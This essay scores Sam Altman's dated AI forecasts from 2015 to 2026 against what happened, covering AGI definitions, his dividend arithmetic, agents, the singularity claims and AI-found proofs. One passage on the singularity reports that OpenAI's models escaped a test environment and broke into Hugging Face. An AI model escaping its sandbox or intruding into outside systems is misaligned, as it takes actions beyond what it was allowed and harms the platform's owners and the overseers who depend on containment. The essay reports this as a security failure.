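# Sam Altman's AI predictions scored against what happened

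## How the predictions are scored, starting with the essays of 2015 and 2021

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He was previously a start-up investor, and since 2015 he has published essays and blog posts about where artificial intelligence is heading, many of which give a date or at least a decade for their predictions. His forecasts matter more than most because he sees OpenAI's systems before the public does, raises money from investors who are betting on what those systems will become, and can speed up or delay the events he forecasts.

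That position gives him good information and a reason to sound confident. In *It's Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word*, David Karpf (2024) pointed out that Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" appeared the week before OpenAI announced $6.6 billion of new funding at a valuation of $157 billion. Karpf concluded that the company's main product is stories. The timing alone doesn't show that Altman disbelieved what he wrote, since founders often raise money on things they sincerely expect. But some of his forecasts about the industry are also arguments for investing in OpenAI. In *Three Observations*, posted in February 2025, Altman (2025) saw no reason for "exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". If investors believe this, their money buys computing power and the forecast becomes more likely to come true.

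Three terms recur in Altman's predictions. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman has since used other definitions, and by 2025 he was calling AGI "a weakly defined term". Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than people across nearly all intellectual work, and there is no agreed test for it. An AI agent uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

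### From a sentence to a verdict

Scoring starts from Altman's exact words and the date he published them, because a paraphrase nearly always makes a prediction firmer or softer. The scorer uses the words to set a threshold, which is the least that would have to happen for the prediction to be true, and a deadline, which is the last date on which it could come true. Altman sometimes states the deadline; otherwise the scorer has to infer it from phrases like "in the next decade". The scorer also notes any hedge, such as "may" or "likely", that lowers the commitment without giving a probability. Finally, someone has to judge whether the evidence meets the threshold. OpenAI is a poor judge of whether it met its own goal, and a professional skeptic isn't much better.

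Each prediction gets one of five verdicts. It is *met* if the event happened by the deadline and reached the threshold set by its wording, and *partly met* if a separable part of it did. It is *missed* if the deadline passed without the event. It is *not yet due* if the deadline is still ahead and nothing has settled the outcome early. It *cannot be scored* if its wording has no threshold, fits any outcome, or depends on a condition that never occurred.

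A verdict records what happened. How good the forecast was is a separate matter, and for that forecasters commonly use the Brier rule, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. The penalty is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

penalty = (*p* − *o*)²

A score of 0 is perfect, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. Forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but announces *p*. The expected penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*.

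Scoring a prediction this way requires a probability, and "may" doesn't give one. If "may" means 30% and the event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If it means 70%, the penalty is 0.49, more than five times as large. When the event does happen, the two penalties are reversed. So a forecaster who writes "may" can claim to have meant 70% after a success and 30% after a failure, and nobody can prove otherwise. Other words are less ambiguous. "Probably" has to mean more than 50%, so the penalty for a "probably" that fails is more than 0.25. A flat "will" means close to 100%, so the penalty when it fails is close to the maximum of 1.

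### "Machine intelligence" (2015)

Altman published "Machine intelligence" in two parts in 2015, before OpenAI existed, so he had less of a fundraising motive here than anywhere else in his record. He wrote of "superhuman machine intelligence", or SMI, which is roughly what he now calls superintelligence. In part 1 he explained why people should fear it, and in part 2 he asked governments to regulate its development.

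Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1* contains almost nothing about timing that can be scored. He wrote that software that improves itself could speed up without much warning, which made it hard to hold strong opinions about whether machine intelligence was "ten or one hundred years away". That was a reasonable admission of ignorance in 2015, but as a forecast it fits any date from 2025 to 2115. He also wrote that progress might look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", and added in parentheses that it might instead be so gradual that people barely noticed. Together, these statements fit any course of events, so the pace can't be scored either.

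Altman committed himself further in part 2, where he wrote that SMI was "probably still decades away". "Decades" means at least two, so he was predicting that SMI probably would not arrive before 2035. The forecast is unusual for him because only an early arrival can refute it. As of December 2026, no system is generally agreed to be superintelligent, and it is too early to score the forecast. Altman has since predicted a much earlier arrival, and if he is right, this older forecast will have been too cautious.

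Altman came closest to giving a method for guessing a date in a footnote to part 2. He told readers to assume that a human brain has 100 trillion synapses and that its neurons fire five times a second, which gives 500 trillion synaptic events per second, and then to ask when a computer could simulate that. He also told them to think about algorithms, but gave no comparable figure for them and no date of his own. Altman also thought in part 2 that the builders of SMI would more likely be a well-resourced group of very smart people than a lone inventor, and that US companies would probably be involved "in some way". That prediction can't be scored yet either, although OpenAI, which he helped to found at the end of 2015, would fit the description.

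The best-known line in the essays is the warning at the start of part 1 that SMI is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". It cannot be scored, and the word "probably" is only a minor reason. A threat is a probability of harm, and Altman gave no figure for it. He ranked SMI above dangers such as an engineered virus, which he thought was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. Humanity's survival to 2026 doesn't count against that ranking, because a danger can be real without the harm occurring, and SMI doesn't exist yet. The claim may still be important, but people have to judge it by argument because a track record can't help.

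In part 1, Altman also complained of "a bad habit of changing the definition of machine intelligence" whenever a program gets good at something. His examples were chess, the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and self-driving cars, each of which had looked like a mark of intelligence until a machine managed it. He was right that this hides progress, which is the reason for fixing a threshold before looking at the evidence. He didn't mention that forecasters can move the threshold just as easily, by lowering it as the deadline approaches.

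### "Moore's Law for Everything" (2021)

By March 2021 Altman was running OpenAI and writing with far less hesitation. *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021), dated March 16, gives a timetable for AI and a tax plan for sharing the resulting wealth. The title refers to Moore's Law, the long-running pattern in which the computing power a given sum buys doubles roughly every two years.

The timetable opens with the prediction that in "the next five years", "computer programs that can think will read legal documents ...". Altman makes this claim without a hedge, and its deadline is March 16, 2026. The threshold is low, because he wrote only that programs would do these things, not that they would read contracts as well as a lawyer or advise patients without a doctor checking. The phrase "that can think" complicates the scoring, since somebody who holds that no program thinks could reject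 the claim whatever happened, but the rest of the sentence can be scored without settling that question.

On those terms, the prediction came true well before the March 2026 deadline. Anyone with a phone could already describe a rash to a chatbot and ask what to do about it, or paste in a lease and ask what a clause meant. The prediction didn't specify how good the advice had to be, but quality still matters because "gives medical advice" would mean little if the advice were useless.

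The best evidence on quality comes from Microsoft. Its researchers built MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents work on a case together like a panel of doctors. They tested it on their own benchmark, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues describe on the *SDBench* project page. The system gets a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests, one turn at a time, until it commits to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" program supplies results from the full case record and makes up realistic ones where the record has none. A "judge" then scores the final diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

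The journal *Science* published the study on October 22, 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. The gap was smaller on more ordinary emergency-department cases, where MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

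The *Science* paper came out in October 2026, seven months after the March deadline, so strictly it can't make the prediction true. An earlier version of the work does fall inside the window. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), dated June 30, 2025, reports that MAI-DxO scored up to 85% on the journal's cases, more than four times the physicians' rate. That ratio overstated the system's advantage, because the 21 doctors, who scored 19.9%, had no search engine, textbook or colleague to consult, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. The advantage fell from about 4.3 to 1 in 2025 to about 2.3 to 1 in 2026, mostly because the later comparison let doctors look things up. Even then, each doctor worked alone, with no specialists to consult, and the patients were simulated. A trial with real patients, at Beth Israel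 Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, is still only planned.

These limits also matter for another sentence in the essay, where Altman wrote that "we can imagine" AI doctors who diagnose health problems "better than any human". Beating generalists who work alone in a simulation doesn't show that an AI can beat any human. But the sentence can't be scored, because Altman gave no date and wrote only that we can imagine such doctors.

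Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive of failed AI predictions, lists the five-year claim as incorrect because no system reliably does either job "at professional standard without human oversight". Altman wrote neither condition, and adding them raises the bar in the way he complained about in 2015. The same entry describes real deployment as "assistive rather than autonomous", which concedes the event as Altman worded it. It also gives the predicted date as 2025, a year too early, and counts the lack of AI on assembly lines as a failure, though Altman had allowed ten years for that. The objection has some merit, because many readers in 2021 surely pictured something closer to a robot lawyer than to a chatbot that explains a lease, and Altman did nothing to discourage them. His loose wording made the prediction easier to meet, so it is fair to record it as met and give him modest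 credit.

The predictions about assembly-line work and AI companions are due by March 2031. Fixed-program robots were welding cars long before 2021, so the test for assembly lines has to be whether machines can adapt to the job as a person would. Altman qualified the companionship prediction with a "maybe" and didn't say how much companionship he meant. Companion chatbots already have devoted users, so somebody could reasonably call that half met today. Without a clear test, it stays at not yet due, as does the assembly-line half.

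The line behind the title of "Moore's Law for Everything" cannot be scored because Altman gave no starting date. He asked readers to "imagine a world" in which the price of everything, including housing and education, halved every two years for decades, which would bring prices down to a thirty-second of their starting level after ten years. He said technology can deliver this. He also wrote that the price of many kinds of labor "will fall toward zero", but only after "sufficiently powerful" AI joins the workforce. If the price doesn't fall, a defender can always say that the AI isn't powerful enough yet.

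### The $13,500 payment

Altman was much more exact about money. He proposed an American Equity Fund that would pay every adult citizen a yearly dividend. Each year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5% of the value of their land in cash. Altman calculated that after a decade the dividend would be about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults.

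His assumptions are all in the essay, so the sum is easy to redo. American companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately held land about $30 trillion, and he assumed that both would double in ten years. Those assumptions alone give $16,000 per person. He also assumed that the tax would reduce the value of the assets by 15%, which closes the gap.

| | Without the 15% fall | With the 15% fall |
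|---|---|---|
| Companies, after doubling | $100 trillion | $85 trillion |
| Land, after doubling | $60 trillion | $51 trillion |
| Total | $160 trillion | $136 trillion |
| 2.5% levy | $4.0 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| Per adult (250 million) | $16,000 | $13,600 |

The remaining $100 is rounding. Half of the payment comes from the doubling. At 2021 values, with the same 15% fall, each adult would get $6,800.

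The arithmetic is correct, but it conflicts with another part of the plan. To soften the change, Altman suggested phasing the tax in, with the full 2.5% rate applying only after GDP had grown 50% from the day the law passed. He noted that the last 50% rise, up to 2019, had taken 13 years, or about 3.2% growth a year. Growing that much in ten years takes about 4.1% a year. Yet he said people would receive the $13,500 even if AI did not speed up growth. At the old pace, even if Congress had passed the law on the day he published, the full rate would still be three years away when the decade ended, and the checks would be smaller than he calculated.

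Congress has not passed such a law. The $13,500 payment depended on the tax, which Altman offered as "a conversation starter", so the payment cannot be scored, either as a broken promise or as a forecast that might still come true in 2031.

The idea has come back in weaker forms. OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" in April 2026, and Fortune (2026) describes a framework in which AI companies would voluntarily donate small stakes, with no annual levy or land tax. By July the stake under discussion was 5% of each big AI company, but Quartz (2026) reports that it was unclear whether OpenAI's rivals would agree and that the deal might need an act of Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders went further with a bill for 50% public ownership of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Fortune (2026) reports that even his plan would pay Americans about $1,000 a year, less than a thirteenth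 of Altman's figure.

### Creative work before physical work (2022)

Altman revised part of his picture a year after the essay. In April 2022 OpenAI unveiled DALL•E 2, a system that makes images from written descriptions. In a blog post on the launch, Altman recalled that a decade earlier most people had expected AI to affect physical labor first, then cognitive labor, and perhaps someday creative work. It now looked to him as if things would go "in the opposite order". As evidence, he wrote that Copilot, an assistant for programmers, was still very far from producing a full program, while DALL•E 2 could already produce a "complete work".

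Altman's 2021 timetable was half right. Contrary to the conventional view, he predicted that AI would reach law and medicine before the assembly line, but he didn't suggest that illustrators might be among the first affected. He described art in the essay as something people would have more time to appreciate once machines did the work.

A predicted order can be tested without a deadline, because it fails as soon as something arrives out of turn. Physical work has stayed last. In June 2025 Altman wrote that robots were "not yet walking the streets", and he was still looking ahead to robots that could do tasks in the real world. It is harder to say whether creative work came before cognitive work. ChatGPT, which drafts memos as readily as poems, came out less than eight months after the DALL•E 2 post, and the two kinds of work have moved almost together since. "Impact" is also ambiguous, since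 a system can be able to do a job years before anyone loses that job to it. The prediction is scored as partly met. Altman hedged it with "looks like" and offered it as a reminder that "predictions about AI are very difficult to make".

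## When AGI and superintelligence would arrive

In May 2023 Altman published "Governance of superintelligence" with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. They wrote that it was "conceivable" that within ten years AI systems would "exceed expert skill level in most domains" and do as much productive work as one of the world's largest corporations. The ten years end in May 2033, so the prediction is not yet due.

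The word "conceivable" hardly commits the three men to anything, since people can call an event conceivable and still give it a 1% chance. They described superintelligence as "dramatically more capable than even AGI", but their threshold, a system that beats experts in most domains, sounds a lot like AGI as OpenAI's Charter defines it. Some of the later trouble over dates comes from this overlap between the two terms.

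### "A few thousand days"

On September 23, 2024, Altman (2024) wrote in *The Intelligence Age* that it was "possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)". He added that it might take longer, but that he was confident of getting there. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*, took the prediction to mean that AI could overtake people sooner than many expect.

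The prediction is not yet due. About 800 days have passed since that post, and the 2,000-day mark falls in March 2030, the 3,000-day mark in December 2032 and the 5,000-day mark in June 2038. "A few thousand" can hardly mean more than 5,000, so June 2038 is the latest the prediction could come true.

Altman's forecast of a few thousand days was barely new. When he wrote the post, the ten-year window from 2023 still had roughly 3,150 days left. The forecast can also be consistent with his 2015 view that such machines were "probably still decades away", because both would be true if the machines arrived between 2035 and June 2038.

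*Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. If governments or AI companies adopt such a limit, superintelligence could arrive later than Altman predicted because of a delay he asked for. He made no exception for that in 2024, so a late arrival would still count as a miss, but it would be weak evidence that he had misjudged the technology.

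### "AGI in 2025" and Trump's term

In November 2024, claims spread online that Altman had promised AGI for 2025. They came from an interview in which Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, asked Altman what he was excited about in 2025. Altman answered "AGI", then said he was more excited about the child he was expecting. In the same interview, he said that "we basically know what to go do" to reach AGI, and that part of it meant "using current models in creative ways".

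Altman's one-word answer about what excited him cannot be scored as a prediction, because he may have been joking or may have meant progress toward AGI during the year. If the answer is read as a date for AGI, it counts as a miss. In June 2025 Altman wrote only of "something close to AGI", and in August 2026 he was still saying that OpenAI was "not quite yet" there.

A month after the Tan interview, at the New York Times DealBook Summit, Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and would "matter much less". Alex Heath of The Verge saw this as an attempt to lower expectations, since OpenAI had said less than two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". The claim about timing cannot be scored without knowing what most people thought. The second claim matters for everything that follows, because Altman was now saying that AGI could arrive without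 changing most of the world.

He gave his clearest AGI deadline a few weeks later. In Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years*, an interview published on January 5, 2025, he said that somebody would probably develop AGI during Donald Trump's term as president, which ends on January 20, 2029. Unlike most of his forecasts, this one has both a date and a minimum probability, since "probably" implies a chance above 50%.

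The prediction is hard to score because the meaning of AGI is unclear. In the same interview, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term" and roughly defined it as an AI system that can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do. He left open whether it had to do the whole job or only part. If part is enough, a defender could claim success today by pointing to Microsoft's diagnostic system, which beat physicians at one piece of a very skilled job. Under the Charter's definition, the claim is still open. The prediction is not yet due, since two years remain and there is no agreement on the easier reading.

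At almost the same time, Altman wrote in the blog post "Reflections" that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The statement gives no date, so it cannot be scored as a prediction of when AGI would arrive. It also added to rumors that the company had already built AGI, and within about two weeks Altman told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025).

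Altman made his firmest statement that September, when he told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be "very surprised" if the world did not have, by 2030, "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune (2025) called this his boldest prediction yet about when AI would surpass human intelligence. His words set a much lower bar, because they don't require AI to surpass people at most things. AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so the prediction was met four years early. This counts even though mathematicians might have solved those problems eventually, because "cannot" has to mean something weaker than "could never". If "very surprised" implies a probability of at least 90%, his Brier penalty is 0.01 or less.

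### Nearly declaring it

In 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and a few days later said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a short item from The Verge, quotes both remarks. Altman also conceded that AGI would take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", though no big one. That weakens his confident claim in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. A company can know the general approach and still have discoveries to make, but needing "a lot" of breakthroughs leaves a large gap in the plan.

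Altman withdrew the statement within days, so there is nothing to score. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thought that neither he nor Altman was the person to declare AGI, according to *Sam Altman's Expanding Empire*.

Altman also suggested in 2026 that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers than outside them, as Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* recounts. The date is exact, but the claim cannot be scored because nobody has a unit for intellectual capacity that covers both people and computer chips. Depending on the unit, the claim could already be true or could be decades off.

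In August, Altman gave another date for AGI. Heath (2026), in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a TIME article based on long interviews with OpenAI's leaders, reported that he expected OpenAI to build, before 2027, a system for its own use that he would be willing to call AGI. The claim is not due until December 31, 2026, a few weeks from now. Because the threshold is what Altman would call AGI and the system would be inside OpenAI, outsiders could confirm little beyond the fact that he had announced it.

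About a week after the TIME article appeared, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Brockman told reporters at the September 3 briefing that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was stating a personal belief and left users to decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, though headlines treated it as OpenAI's announcement. His statement doesn't settle Altman's prediction, since he can't speak for what Altman would call AGI. Earlier in the year, Brockman had estimated that we were 80% of the way to AGI, without giving a measure for the other 20%. His reason was that the models were capable but "not fully connected to the world", according to *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*.

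Altman had just said on a podcast that AGI was "like an irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes's blog post *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026). He made the remark within roughly two weeks of promising a system he would call AGI.

### What the word has meant

Altman and OpenAI have described AGI in at least five ways since the company was founded, and only the first includes much that anyone could test.

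| Source | Description of AGI | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Charter, 2018 | Highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | AI against paid workers, job by job |
| Five levels, July 2024 | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organizations | The level reached, but no level has the name AGI |
| Bloomberg interview, January 2025 | Can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do | Some jobs, but not how much of each |
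| "Three Observations", February 2025 | "Weakly defined"; complex problems "at human level, in many fields" | Little, since "many" has no number |
| Altman, August 2025 | "Not a super useful term" | Nothing |

The bar for AGI dropped between 2018 and February 2025. "Outperform" became "at human level", "most" work became "many fields", and the requirement of high autonomy disappeared. In 2015, Altman had complained about people raising the bar. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 Scientific American article, that the pressure is now to lower it, with the leading AI companies trying to erase the distinction between human and machine.

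For several years, the definition of AGI also had large financial consequences. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, held rights to the technology that OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when AGI had arrived. Such a decision could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, which defined AGI as a system able to generate $100 billion in profit. In February 2025, Altman, wary of the contract, added a footnote to "Three Observations" saying that he did not intend to change the contract's definitions. He called the footnote silly and blamed journalists for making it necessary.

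In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They have since removed the trigger. When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer had contractual force and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, read this as an admission that AGI had become a marketing term, and thought it flippant of OpenAI to use the term at a product launch after spending years giving it so much meaning.

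The timing supports Siegler. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to the AGI era only once the words had no legal effect, and on the day the company had a model to sell. But the contract fits poorly with the broader charge that OpenAI changes the definition to suit itself. While the clause was in force, declaring AGI early could have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, which gave the company a self-interested reason to loosen its definition. Instead, Altman denied the AGI rumors in January 2025. His restraint doesn't prove good faith, since he may have wanted to keep Microsoft's money and computers.

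Another, innocent explanation for the drift is that a single threshold fits this kind of progress badly. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Any single threshold will therefore misclassify some systems. Google DeepMind's researchers dealt with half of this problem in 2023 by grading AI as "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman". Fortune (2024) noted that they placed no general system above the lowest grade at the time.

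This explanation is right about the concept, but it isn't a defense of Altman's forecasts. He can't meaningfully predict when AGI will arrive if the term is too vague to define, and he called it sloppy in the same interview where he predicted it would probably arrive by January 2029. He could have made a prediction about a specific task, a wage bill or a benchmark instead. It is fairest to judge each forecast by the definition he was using when he made it, and by the Charter's definition where he gave none.

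### Whether the Charter's test is met in December 2026

The Charter's definition of AGI covers "most economically valuable work", and a great deal of paid work, from nursing to roofing, is physical work that robots do little of. Even on a generous reading that counts only computer work, the public evidence doesn't show that AI meets the definition. At Astra's launch, OpenAI showed Astra formatting a legal contract and said it could fill out a draft tax return, but Axios cautioned that nobody yet knew how reliably it would do such work outside a demonstration.

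OpenAI's defenders have a better case on the word "outperform". Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who championed the term AGI before companies took it up, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster. He meant this as a criticism, and he thinks the system lacks a creative spark. By the Charter's standard it is closer to praise, since a worker who does the same job in a tenth of the time outperforms a slower one. But speed only counts where the work is good enough to accept, and one researcher's experience can't show that Astra meets that bar for most paid work.

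Other objections to calling today's systems AGI have no bearing on the Charter's definition, which depends on whether a system can do most of the economy's work. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, argues that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet to learn, but the definition doesn't depend on how much a system had to read. It also doesn't support the 2023 argument by Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig that AGI had already arrived because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. That ability may be generality, but it doesn't amount to doing most of the economy's work.

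As of December 2026, AI has not met the Charter's definition. AI companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the ones they sell, and one of those might do better, but outsiders can't examine them to verify a public claim. AI could still meet the January 2029 deadline if only computer work counts, but two years is very little time if physical work counts too.

### Past the horizon, inside, and on the eve

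Altman has also made three statements about the singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress becomes too fast for people to follow or predict. On June 10, 2025, he opened "The Gentle Singularity" with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can return, and the singularity lies inside it, so this implied that the AI singularity was still ahead. On July 25, 2026, he said on the podcast "Relentless" that "We're now, like, in the singularity", as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported. But on a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he agreed with people in San Francisco who think "we are on the eve of the singularity", which would mean it had not yet begun.

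Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, points out that the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold, so none of the three claims can be scored. The last two still conflict under any fixed threshold, because if the world was in the singularity in July, it can't have been waiting for it in December.

Altman's best defense is in the 2025 essay, where he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit" along one smooth curve. On that view, "in" and "on the eve" loosely describe neighboring points on the curve. But if the change is gradual enough to excuse the wording, it has no distinct starting point, so there was no event for him to announce in July.

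Altman made the July claim days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An expert consulted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* denied that the break-in proved the claim, and Riemer and Peter (2026) rejected the claim outright in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. The break-in was a serious security failure, but breaking into a computer does not show that a system can build a better version of itself.

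ABC News took the singularity to mean that AI can improve itself. By that standard, Altman's December remarks undercut his July ones. In 2025 he had described AI-assisted research as "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", the process in which AI builds better AI. In December 2026 he still spoke of full recursive self-improvement as a button to push in the future, and Sanders quotes him as saying his confidence that nothing would go wrong for people was "not super-high". He also told the podcast's hosts that he could not make a confident prediction about 2029. The deadline for his claim about AGI in Trump's term is January 20 of that year.

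## What AI systems would be able to do, year by year

Altman has also predicted what AI systems would do in particular years. Most of these predictions are for no more than a year or two ahead and describe work that outsiders can inspect, so they are easier to score than his dates for AGI.

### Agents in 2025

In "Reflections", the January 2025 post in which he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, Altman wrote that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might "materially change the output of companies". The "may" soon went missing. VentureBeat quoted the sentence correctly but put it under a heading that said agents "will join the workforce this year". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, then said that 2025 would be the year ChatGPT started "doing things in the real world for you", such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms, as Newport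 recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

The prediction that the first agents would join the workforce is easy to meet, because it requires only that some agents do some paid work. In February 2025 Altman described a programming agent that would "eventually" handle tasks of up to a couple of days, but would need a lot of supervision and be "surprisingly bad" at some things. OpenAI released a coding agent, Codex, that April. Programmers gave it and its rivals real work, so this half of the forecast came true, at least in software.

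METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, to measure how hard each one is, then has models try the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long those people take, that it completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon at about an hour in March 2025 and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached five or six hours by December 2025. An agent that fails half of its five-hour tasks can still help a programmer, who can run the code to see whether it works, but it is much less useful to someone who has to redo the job to find the mistakes.

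Outside programming, agents could do very little on their own. Mazeika and colleagues showed this in October 2025 with the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, game development and video. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. An agent gets no credit for doing most of a project well if it botches the rest, even though the partial work might have helped a freelancer.

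The second half of the forecast was that the output of companies would change. OpenAI is a good test of this because it had the newest agents and a staff who knew how to use them. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), its median researcher was using coding agents "only in modest amounts" at the start of 2026. Until June, the agents' total running time in the research division was less than the staff's working time. If agents had barely changed the typical OpenAI researcher's day by January 2026, they are unlikely to have changed the output of ordinary companies in 2025.

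McKinsey's survey of companies, *The state of AI in 2026*, supports the same conclusion. In August 2026, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. Profit is an imperfect measure of output, because a company can produce more and pass the savings on to its customers. The question also covers every kind of AI, so some of the 37% may never have used an agent. But if agents had materially changed what companies produce, the share should have risen as agents spread.

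The forecast about agents partly came true. Agents joined the workforce in programming, but the evidence doesn't show that they materially changed companies' output in 2025. Newport's title is too harsh because it treats the whole forecast as a failure.

Much of what Altman described came a year late. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) thought that models released around November 2025 had crossed "an invisible capability line", after which many harder coding problems became solvable. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest among people who weren't software developers. Most of these researchers work for OpenAI and the others include paid contractors, but the growth fits what Willison saw from outside the company. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude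 Fable 5.2 model had scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, more than sixteen times the best score of a year earlier. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same comparison. Even the best agent fell short of the human professional on most projects.

### New insights in 2026

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". "Likely" commits him to a probability above 50%, but "novel insights" is vague. On a lenient reading, such systems arrived before 2026. GPT-5 case studies that OpenAI published in late 2025 included new scientific results, although the company chose the examples and warned that "expert oversight remains essential". A fairer test is whether AI found something important that experts had looked for and missed.

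It did, and the clearest case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem with *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but according to the hypothesis, no method could reduce it below some fixed fraction of *n*.

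In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof that the hypothesis is false, which The New York Times covered in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. A method that takes 2 to the power √*n* steps, for example, would refute the hypothesis. With 10,000 variables its exponent would be 100, only 1% of *n*, and the percentage would keep shrinking as the problem grew. The method would still be slower on large problems than any polynomial-time method, one whose steps grow like *n*² or *n*³, so the refutation leaves the P versus NP question open. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments can no longer rely on it.

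People contributed little to the central idea. Anthropic published its own refutation of the hypothesis and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. OpenAI's proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Human researchers had built the models and made the hypothesis famous, and some posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

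Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, credits Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge jointly with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean before Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

AI systems also made mistakes. OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results on October 6, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But Altman didn't say that the systems would always be right or would work alone. Anthropic's results also count, because he didn't limit the prediction to OpenAI's systems. The prediction is met, and if anything he was too cautious. If "likely" meant 70%, his Brier penalty is 0.09, and a higher probability would have lowered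 it.

### Robots in 2027

Altman was less sure when he wrote in the same essay that 2027 "may" bring robots able to "do tasks in the real world". As with his assembly-line prediction, the test has to be whether the robots can adapt, here to varied, unfamiliar jobs outside a factory.

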